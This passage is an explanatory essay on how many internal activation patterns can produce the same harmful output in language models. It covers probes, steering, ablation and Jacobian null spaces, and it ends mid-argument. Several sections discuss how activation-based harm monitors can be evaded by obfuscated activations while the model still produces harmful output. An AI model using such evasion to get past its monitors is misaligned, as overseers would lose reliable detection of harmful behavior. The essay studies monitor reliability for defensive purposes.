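# How many internal representations can produce the same harmful behavior in a language model

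## Activations, directions and what "harmfulness" can mean inside a model

A language model has representational multiplicity when several distinct internal representations lead to the same behavior. To predict what comes next in a text, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can extract information from these numbers, such as what language the text is in, whether a statement is true or how harmful a request is.

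The number of internal representations that can produce the same harmful behavior matters in practice, because some safety methods look for harm in a model's activations as well as in its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs small classifiers on the activations of user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so the classifiers add almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas a second language model that checks every conversation could double that cost. But engineers can fit a classifier only to the activations they have collected. If quite different activations can also produce the same harmful output, the classifier may miss them, so a classifier that finds no harm is weaker evidence of safety than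 it seems.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length: 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 5,120 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba that appear below. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions and adds its result to the vector. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on that one position and adds a result of its own. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this in essence as

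x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each block adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A course page from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University traces this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the value of that total at one layer and one token position. In a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers, a token might enter a layer as (1, −1). Attention adds (2, 0), the MLP adds (1, 2), and the activation after the layer is (4, 1). Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation can reflect a whole request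 only from the request's last token onwards.

The later blocks use the stream by taking dot products, which means multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight and adding up the products. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and activation (4, 1), the result is 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. These particular weights form a vector of length one, called a direction, and the dot product measures how far the activation extends along it. Adding a vector at right angles to the direction does not change the result. An early layer can therefore record a fact by adding a vector along some direction, and a later layer can recover it with a dot product along the same direction, unaffected by what other blocks have written at right angles. Arditi and colleagues list studies of such directions for truth, humor, sentiment and topic, among others. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent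 concepts as directions in activation space. It remains a hypothesis because layers also rescale vectors and pass them through nonlinear functions, and nothing in the architecture forces a concept into one direction.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees.

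### Finding a direction, reading it and changing it

Suppose that two harmful requests give the toy model the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give it (1, −1) and (3, −3). The simplest way to find a direction that separates them is to subtract the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) = (5, 2) − (2, −2) = (3, 4)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector for every layer at each of several token positions.

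The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to harm. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words that harmless ones lack, so r may largely encode vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) addresses this with XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

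A linear probe is a classifier that computes

score = w·x + b

and flags the input if the score, or a probability that the engineers derive from it, exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as well as possible. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2.1, the two harmful activations score 1.1 and 3.9 and the two harmless ones −2.3 and −2.7, so a threshold of zero sorts all four correctly. Now move the first activation a long way at right angles to w, from (4, 1) to (8, −2). Its score is still 1.1. A probe is sensitive to one direction out of thousands, and two activations that it scores alike may have little else in common. Kramár and colleagues average the score over all tokens of the input in the simplest of their probes, and use more elaborate ones for long inputs, where harmful content may occupy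 a small part of the text.

Probing leaves the model alone. To learn whether a direction has any effect, researchers intervene, and steering is the more direct way of doing so. It adds a multiple of the vector to the activation and lets the model carry on from there:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the harmless activation (1, −1) becomes (4, 3), and its component along r̂ rises from −0.2 to 4.8, above the harmful average of 4.6. When Arditi and colleagues made this change at one layer and all token positions, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

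Directional ablation does the opposite and removes the component along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The harmful activation (6, 3) has a component of 6.0 along r̂. Subtracting 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose component along r̂ is zero. Arditi and colleagues apply this ablation at every layer and token position so that no later block can add the direction back. If ablating the direction removes a behavior, the direction was necessary for that behavior in that setting. Steering that produces the behavior shows that the direction was sufficient, at least together with everything else the model was computing.

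Ablation sets an activation's component along r̂ to zero. In the toy example, this puts a harmful activation near the harmless ones only because the harmless average along r̂, −0.4, happens to be close to zero. If every activation carried an extra (10, 0), the harmless average would be 5.6 and the harmful average 10.6, both far from zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out more generally that the edited vector is not guaranteed to land in a meaningful part of activation space, and that some models respond to the edit with nonsense. A behavior can therefore disappear after ablation because the edit broke the model.

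### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers choose a probe's threshold, and a lower threshold generally flags more inputs, both harmful and harmless. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Each is hard to interpret without the other, so careful studies fix the false-positive rate first and then report recall.

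*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 45.8%, 63.9% and 67.0% of harmful requests at false-positive rates of 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4%, respectively. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, the strictest threshold would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 40 harmless requests. The loosest would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 436.

Many papers instead report the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including those no operator would accept. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, but it detected 56.8% of the cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

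A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the researchers chose. Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. Two detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated the model's own refusals as a detector. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts that each method caught. Monitoring activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

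### Three meanings of harmfulness

That last comparison makes sense only if a model's refusal and its internal assessment of a request can vary independently. The literature uses "harmfulness" for the refusal, the assessment, and the writing of harmful text.

A model recognizes harm, in the sense used here, if its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a form that its later computation can use. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this recognition in harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. At the last token of the request, the activations of wrongly refused requests mostly resembled those of other harmless requests, but at the last token before the reply they resembled those of other refused requests. The researchers then added a question to each request, asking whether it could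 cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, taken from the last token of the request, pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction, taken from the last token before the reply, generally left it at "No".

The harmfulness direction does more than push a model towards agreement, because without the attached question it made models refuse harmless requests. This happened in up to 94% of cases on Llama 3, though far less often on Qwen2 and Llama 2.

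The decision to refuse is the second meaning. Mishra and colleagues describe any harm score as a mixture,

score = a × judgment + b × plan + error

where the judgment concerns the request and the plan is the model's own propensity to refuse it. On ordinary prompts the two go together, so high accuracy cannot show which one a monitor has picked up. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared 15 models on prompts where one model refused and another did not, of which every pair of models had between 115 and 317. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of which model refused, and the signal just before the reply followed each model's own refusals. They add a caution: if all the models shared some component of the plan, it would look like judgment in this test.

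Harmfulness can also refer to the production of harmful output. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this by changing the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces, rather than its activations. They pruned, or set to zero, roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, choosing those that mattered most for harmful answers and little for ordinary tasks. Harmful output fell sharply, even when the model could not refuse, but the pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful output, so the knowledge was still in the model. Orgad and colleagues state that they showed the pruned parameters to be necessary for harmful output but not sufficient, since those parameters do nothing useful on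 their own.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) places the three at different depths of the network: early layers detect harmfulness in context, late layers produce the response together with a signal of harm, and a sparse set of neurons at the end blocks the harmful text or lets it through. Orgad and colleagues also separate recognizing harm from blocking it, but they found that refusal is confined to a short run of layers while harmful generation is spread over many.

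The distinction also matters when scoring outputs. A model that responds to "How to kill a Python process?" with a lecture on violence has refused, but neither the lecture nor a proper answer would be harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a moderation tool, therefore labels the harmfulness of the prompt, the harmfulness of the response and refusal separately. Its human annotators agreed more on refusal (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on harmful prompts (0.55) or harmful responses (0.50). Harmfulness labels are therefore somewhat vague, and so is any harmfulness direction derived from them.

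A vector's name is a poor guide to which of the three it captures. The token position it comes from and the tests it has passed are better evidence. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction both come from subtracting activations on harmless instructions from activations on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from tokens after the instruction, and chose it from a pool of candidates because adding it caused refusal and ablating it stopped refusal. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from the instruction's last token.

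### Four claims about multiplicity

The statement that a harmful behavior has "many representations" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can express any of these:

- Many activations lead to one output.
- Many directions allow a probe to read a property such as harmfulness.
- Many directions steer the behavior.
- Several independent mechanisms cause the behavior.

They range from weak to strong, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. To see why, suppose the toy model refuses whenever the first number of the activation is greater than 3.5 and ignores the second number.

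Then (4, 1), (4, −50), (900, 7) and infinitely many other activations all produce a refusal. This is the weakest kind of multiplicity, and it doesn't determine how many directions a probe could use. If the second number varied widely and had no connection with harm, only directions close to the first axis would separate the two kinds of request.

In the four example activations, the second number happens to correlate with harm. A probe along (1, 0) separates harmful from harmless, and so does a probe along (0, 1), although the two directions are orthogonal. But steering along (0, 1) never changes whether this model refuses. In real models too, probes along different directions can work about equally well. Tsatsos found that further training of four base models, either for chat or on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35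 degrees, while the old probe's AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This result does not establish that the model's own computation relies on any of these directions.

Steering gives more direct evidence about causes, but it doesn't show how many there are. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (1, −1) makes the toy model refuse, and so does adding (3, −4). These two vectors have a cosine of −0.28, yet both work because they raise the first number by 3. Ablation can mislead in the same way, since removing either (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8) stops the refusal of both harmful requests. The harmfulness and refusal directions of Zhao and colleagues have a cosine of only about 0.1 on Llama 2, and both can elicit refusal. That is compatible with two routes to refusal or with one route that can be entered at two points. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes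 geometrically distinct directions that give similar refusal rates, and also a shared direction whose ablation suppresses refusal across categories. We would expect many steering directions with a large common component if they relied on much of the same machinery.

To show that two mechanisms are independent, an experiment has to disable one and find the other still working. If the toy activation had a third number, and the model also refused whenever that number exceeded 2, a request that triggered both rules would still be refused after the first number was ablated. Orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent. The axes of the first and second numbers are at right angles, but if a later layer adds the first number to the second, removing the first also changes the second. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces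 orthogonality with a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer.

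## Why theory expects many activations for one output

The weakest of the four claims, that many activations lead to one output, is largely a matter of mathematics. If we fix the prompt, the layer, and the activations at earlier token positions, the layers above compute a function F from the activation h at the last position to the logits, the scores for every token in the vocabulary. The question is how many values of h give the same F(h).

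Comparing the size of an activation with the size of the output does not show whether different activations produce the same output. A linear function from three numbers to two must give some different inputs the same output, but a language model turns a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of logits, so every activation could have its own logits. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) gives the rule for a linear layer with matrix A and n input numbers. The input changes that leave the output exactly the same form a space of dimension n − rank(A), where the rank is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication by A. If the rank is n, which is possible only when the output has at least as many numbers as the input, every nonzero change to the input changes the output.

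Some parts of a transformer lose information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points to bottlenecks and to the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the output matrix of an MLP discards three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's internal activations. But each block adds its output to the residual stream, so information that one block doesn't use is still available to the next. With three layers of a model still to run, the same study looked for a subspace of the residual stream that had no effect on any later component, and found none.

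Different activations can produce exactly the same logits because of the final normalization, which divides the activation by a measure of its size just before the model computes the logits. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) writes this measure as the square root of the activation's variance. Doubling the activation doubles the divisor, so the activations (4, 1) and (8, 2) after the last layer lead to the same logits. This does not hold at earlier layers, because later blocks add results that do not double with the activation.

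*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to output distributions. Both idealize activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. If "same output" means an identical output distribution, practically no two prompts share an output. This is compatible with many activations sharing one, because the prompts up to a given length are finite in number and reach only scattered points of a continuous space. For example, the function that returns the first of two numbers gives the same result everywhere on a vertical line, but different results for the points (1, 5), (2, −3) and (3, 0). Researchers can steer a model's activations to points between those that prompts reach. *On Surjectivity of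 Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a standard kind of block, which normalizes its input first, can produce any output vector from at least one input, but the theorem does not give the number of such inputs.

### Directions that change nothing to first order

The usual argument for multiplicity looks at small changes. If a researcher adds a vector v to the activation with strength α, the logits o change approximately in proportion:

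o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes with the j-th number of the activation. The vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 form its null space. Adding such a vector to v has no effect in this approximation:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Suppose an activation has three numbers and only the first two affect the output. Then the steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have the same effect on the output, and so does (2, 1, β) for any β.

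Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a proposition. They consider a researcher who can read and change activations at one layer, and call two steering vectors equivalent if they give the same output for every prompt and at every strength. Within the linear approximation, they conclude, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it. Behavior therefore cannot identify which one is the real one. They list these assumptions:

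- The functions involved are differentiable almost everywhere, so a Jacobian exists.
- The prompts are varied enough that different levels of the trait produce distinguishable activations.
- The Jacobian has rank at least 1, so steering can affect the output at all.

None of the three guarantees a null space, which requires the rank of the Jacobian J to be smaller than the number of dimensions d. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this premise separately, noting that the "effective" rank of such Jacobians is often much lower than d. They also argue that more prompts would not help, because a vector that lies in the null space for every prompt has no effect on any output.

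Even if the premise is true, the infinitely many equivalent vectors differ only in a component that has no effect. In the three-number example, they all contain (2, 1), and a researcher who knows J can recover this shared part by removing the component in the null space. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a steering vector found by experiment is exactly the model's own representation, but it gives no reason to think that the model has two ways of producing the behavior.

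A second ambiguity concerns the weights. If we transform every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the network behaves exactly as before, but producing a given effect now takes a different steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath present this as a separate result because it requires changing the model's parameters, which steering does not do. Still, it shows that the numbers in a direction have meaning only in relation to the weights that multiply them.

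### The experiments on steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer. The traits were formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, so the results apply to harmful behavior only by analogy. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a professional email and for a text to a friend. Pretrained classifiers scored the steered replies from 0 to 1. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted two vectors as equivalent if d was between −0.2 and 0.2.

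The main test compared replies on 100 new prompts under steering with v and with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it. With ten random vectors for each trait, the size of d averaged 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen. The scores stayed close as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3. In a larger run with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.080 to 0.291, and three of the ten averages exceeded the threshold of 0.2 (sentiment on both models and politeness on Llama).

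Another method uses the direction in which the activations varied most as its vector. The cosine similarity between this vector and v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the absolute value of d never exceeded 0.252. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart and d was 0.19.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. A low d can mean that two vectors work equally well or that neither does much, and the tables of classifier scores don't include an unsteered model for comparison. In the main test, v is a raw difference of averages and the added vector has length one. If v is much longer, the addition might be too small to matter in any model. The random vectors are also only at right angles to v, which doesn't put them in the null space. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on other sets of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness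 on prompts like those they had extracted the vector from. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but higher variance alone would make Cohen's d smaller, because it increases the divisor.

The paper's last test measures how far the logits move instead of using classifiers. On Llama, the added vector, which had the same length as v, moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as steering with v had. On Qwen, it moved them 85% to 105% as far. These are large shifts for a vector that is supposed to have little effect on the output. If v lay entirely in the part of the space that affects the output, and the model were equally sensitive to every direction there, the paper's estimates of the size of that part would imply shifts of about 12% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

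Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as support, because the movement was smaller than when they replaced v with a random vector. The ratio of the two distances was 0.47 to 0.68 on Llama and 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen. But replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a vector of the same length, because replacement also removes v, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. A model with no null space, equally sensitive to every direction, would therefore produce a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is close to the Qwen results.

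### Rank, shared null spaces and small steps

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of J's null space in trained models from the activations of 200 prompts. They counted the directions in which these activations varied appreciably, found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 for Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen, and took the rest to be null. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 1,849 of Qwen's directions would look null even if the model used all of them.

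The deeper problem is that a direction along which activations hardly vary may still strongly affect the output when someone pushes along it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-dimensional example to prove that variation and influence are unrelated for an averaged Jacobian. In the example, later layers respond consistently to changes along the first axis, but the activations vary mostly along the second. The first axis's share of the variance is β/(1 + β), and β can be arbitrarily small without changing the Jacobians. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimate matches the null space in their proof.

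*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from exact Jacobians computed for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. A layer's condition number is the factor by which it stretches its most amplified direction relative to its least amplified one. In Llama, it was between about 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose to around a million in early and late ones. These layers severely distort the space, but because their condition numbers are finite, even the weakest direction gets through. A stack of such layers therefore has no exact null space, and the only direction lost completely is the one that the final normalization discards.

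Many directions are transmitted only weakly. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all of Llama's layers together, the product had an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. They describe the first figure as about seven directions surviving, which overstates the loss, because effective rank is a weighted count in which the strongest directions dominate. A matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1 has rank 2 but an effective rank of only 1.06, yet a step in the weaker direction has just as much effect as one in the stronger direction if it is ten times as long. They also computed each Jacobian for a single token in isolation, which leaves out effects that reach the output through attention between tokens.

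The decline from strong to weak directions is gradual. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the 100 largest amplification factors between the middle and the end of four other models. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) divide the 2,304 directions at one layer of Gemma-2-2B into 1,536 "live" and 768 "quiet" ones. They tried several cut-offs and caution that the quiet directions may not be an exact null space and may matter in some contexts.

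That caution matters because the proposition needs vectors that are null for all prompts at once. If one prompt's Jacobian maps the second axis to zero and another's maps the first axis to zero, each has a null space, but no nonzero vector is in both. Averaging over prompts can conceal this. In an example from Ostrow and colleagues, the response along one axis has opposite signs in different contexts, so the average is zero even though the direction affects the output in every context. Their exact Jacobians of real models also differed noticeably from the average Jacobian.

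A step along a null direction of the Jacobian is only guaranteed to leave the output nearly unchanged if the step is small. If the output is x₁ + x₂², the Jacobian at (2, 0) is (1, 0), so the second axis is null. A step of 0.1 along that axis changes the output by 0.01, but a step of 3 changes it by 9. Real models are strongly nonlinear too. Golden found that multiplying a prompt's input vectors by the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. A modified Jacobian, which treats the nonlinear parts as constants, reproduces it almost exactly, but only at that input and not at nearby ones. The ordinary Jacobian was tested over steps as large as the input itself, so its failure does not rule out the linear approximation for gentle steering.

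Nonlinearity can also make outputs more alike. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions of activation space within which a model's outputs are very similar. The function from activations to outputs is almost flat there, so many activations give nearly the same output even without a null space.

For the full set of logits, theory and measurement support the modest claim that many steering vectors are equivalent within some tolerance, for steps of limited length. Venkatesh and Kurapath's stronger claim, that infinitely many vectors are exactly equivalent, depends on a large shared null space that does not appear in the exact Jacobians.

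### What counts as the same output

Suppose we count two outputs as the same whenever they have the same most likely next token, even if their logits differ. Unless two tokens are tied for most likely, the logits can all shift slightly without changing the top token, so every activation has a small ball of neighbors with the same output.

A single number, such as the probability that the model's reply will be harmful, has a Jacobian with one row. The Jacobian's rank is therefore at most 1, and its null space in Llama-3.1-8B has at least 4,095 dimensions. This bound requires no measurement or assumption about effective rank. It also applies beyond small steps, because wherever the number has a nonzero slope, the activations that share its exact value form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. In the example with x₁ + x₂², the points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 2) all give an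 output of 2 and lie on one curve.

At the coarsest level, an output is either harmful or not. If a model has exactly one true harm direction u and replies harmfully whenever u·h exceeds a threshold t, its harmful activations h fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These activations can differ in any direction perpendicular to u without changing whether the reply is harmful, just as the second number made no difference to the toy model that refused whenever the first number exceeded 3.5.

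A single harm direction u would produce a large and varied set of harmful activations, consisting of every activation h in the half-space u·h > t, so finding such a set is not evidence against a single direction. A probe along u would identify these activations without error. In a sense, the activations behind a harmful behavior always share a property, because the later layers turn them all into harmful output. A detector could run those layers and check, but that amounts to letting the model reply and reading the text. The open question is whether the activations share a property simple enough for a probe to detect.

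### A probe that fails with only one causal direction

A probe may fail even when that simple property exists. Suppose the behavior depends only on the direction u = (1, 0), and the model replies harmfully when u·h is greater than zero. An engineer collects harmful requests whose activations average (2, 1.5) and harmless ones whose activations average (−2, −1.5). The second number doesn't affect the model's behavior, but it happens to correlate with harm in the collected data. The difference in means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length gives the probe direction w = (0.8, 0.6). With a threshold of zero, this probe classifies both averages correctly.

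Compare two activations:

| Activation | Behavior score u·h | Probe score w·h |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.6 |
| (2, −3) | 2 | −0.2 |

The model behaves identically in both cases, but the probe flags only (2, 0). The probe fails because its score depends partly on a number that doesn't affect the behavior. It didn't miss a second mechanism, because a single direction causes the behavior in both cases.

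The same holds in any number of dimensions. If θ is the angle between the probe direction and the causal one, the probe score can be split into two parts:

w·h = cos θ (u·h) + sin θ (n·h)

Here n is the direction at right angles to u towards which the probe leans. The behavior does not depend on n·h, so n·h can take any value, including one that cancels the u·h term in the probe's output. With w = (0.8, 0.6) and a behavior score of 2, the probe misses every activation whose second number is below −2.67. At the same score, a more accurate probe with a cosine of 0.99 to u would miss only activations where n·h is below about −14, and only a probe exactly parallel to u would miss none.

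In this example, the engineer can easily fix the probe by adding harmful activations like (2, −3) to the training data, which will turn the probe towards u. This works because a single direction separates all the harmful activations from the harmless ones. If the model instead replied harmfully whenever the two numbers had the same sign, no linear probe could classify all the activations correctly, whatever data the engineer collected.

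Only experiments on real models can establish whether harmful replies occur with benign-looking activations, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether any actual prompt produces an activation like (2, −3). Prompts produce only some of the activations in the half-space, and two numbers that are independent in principle may always vary together in practice.

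## What harmful outputs with benign-looking activations do and do not show

Real models can produce harmful output from activations that a probe scores as harmless. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, showed this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Retraining a probe on the activations it had missed did not solve the problem, even after more than 70 rounds. Ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse) mostly remained detectable. For the median type, the better probes caught over 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the model wrote SQL database queries, evading the probes made its code wrong more often. The researchers also could not make activations nearly orthogonal to normal ones without ruining the output.

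Bailey and colleagues concluded in their 2024 abstract that neural activations are "highly malleable". In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they instead called the results "nuanced", added that some kinds of probe are more robust than others, and presented the loss of performance on SQL as a drawback of evading monitors.

Bailey and colleagues also argue in the 2024 paper that if only activations along a single harmfulness direction could produce harmful behavior, a linear probe for that direction would be impossible to evade. Since new activations kept getting past the retrained probes, they infer that there is no single harmfulness direction, nor any other simple representation that a monitor could rely on. They add that the result for one type of probe "arguably" means there are more than 70 harmfulness directions.

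The first step is correct, because a probe exactly parallel to the only causal direction would miss nothing. But the conclusion follows only if the retrained probes had come close to that direction, supposing it exists. At least four explanations are compatible with a harmful output whose activations look benign:

- The model has several real representations of harm, and the probe covers only some of them.
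- One direction causes the behavior, and the probe only approximates it.
- The activations lie outside the range that the probe was trained on.
- The probe reads whether the model recognizes harm, but the output depends on something else.

More than one of these could be true at once.

### Several representations of harm

If a model represents harm in several ways, a probe trained on one representation will miss the others. Retraining will add them one by one, and the misses will stop only when the probe covers every representation. The results of the 70 rounds fit this explanation. The retrained probes caught all the activations from earlier rounds, but new activations could still score as low as those of harmless requests.

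*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) seems to support the same conclusion. The study trained probes for individual categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, removed each probe's direction from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still highly accurate, so the removed direction did not hold all the information about its category.

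However, counting directions in this way can badly overstate how many there are. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) examined a method that repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe works. They applied it to activations of BERT, an older language model, from which a probe could tell the gender of the person in a short biography with 99.3% accuracy. One round lowered accuracy only to 99.0%, and 100 rounds lowered it to 53.2%, about what one would get by always guessing the more common gender. But removing a single direction, chosen to do the most damage to any linear probe, lowered accuracy to 52.5%, even though the slow decline over 100 rounds and earlier work had both suggested that BERT spreads gender over many directions.

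The repeated method needed so many rounds because the direction a probe uses to predict a property may not be the one that must be removed to make prediction impossible. Ravfogel and colleagues measured only what linear probes can detect. In a similar experiment on word vectors, nonlinear classifiers could still identify gender with over 90% accuracy. Neither experiment shows which directions BERT itself uses.

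The SQL result gives a reason to doubt that the alternatives, if they exist, are equally good. The code got worse as the monitors covered more layers, which should not have happened if the model could write SQL equally well from many different activations. Bailey and colleagues suggest that there may be many ways to represent the task but that not all of them support the same quality of reasoning. The probes may also have picked up directions that the model needed. The harmful replies may have got worse too without anyone noticing, because the scoring of harmfulness was less demanding than running code and checking the result.

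### One direction that the probe approximates

A probe can miss harmful activations even when a single direction causes the behavior. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it missed them because it gave weight to a number that happened to correlate with harm. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn to do this even when it doesn't improve the probe's accuracy.

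Suppose only the first number of an activation is related to harm. The harmful examples are (1, 1) and (4, −1), and the harmless ones are (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). The first number alone separates them perfectly. But a common way of training classifiers chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. The margin is 1 with the probe direction (1, 0) and 1.41 with (0.71, 0.71), so training produces the second direction, which gives half its weight to the irrelevant number. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the irrelevant features also separate the examples closest to the boundary. They note that logistic regression, the usual method for training linear probes, approaches the same solution under mild conditions if training continues long enough.

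If this is the explanation, retraining on missed activations should turn the probe towards the causal direction and make it harder to evade. Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign of improvement, but say they cannot rule out that the process would eventually converge. The strength of this evidence against a single direction depends on how many rounds of retraining we should expect convergence to take.

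### What 70 rounds can show

A toy model can roughly illustrate what is possible, though it is not a measurement of any language model. Suppose an activation consists of d numbers, and the model replies harmfully whenever the first number is greater than zero. The probe adds up all d numbers and flags the activation if the sum is positive.

With d = 3, the harmful activation (2, −3, 0) has a score of −1, so the probe misses it. The engineer corrects the error by setting the weight on the second number to zero. The probe then misses (2, 0, −3), so the engineer sets the weight on the third number to zero too. After these two corrections, the probe uses only the first number and misses nothing. With d numbers, the same process takes d − 1 rounds. Activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 4,096 numbers, so the process could take 4,095 rounds, and 70 rounds would have corrected less than 2% of the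 errors. The probe can therefore fail many times even though a single direction causes every harmful reply.

The count depends on these assumptions:

- The probe reads one layer and starts with a wrong weight on every irrelevant number.
- Harmful activations can vary freely in each of those numbers.
- Each miss reveals only one error, and the correction fixes that error without creating others.

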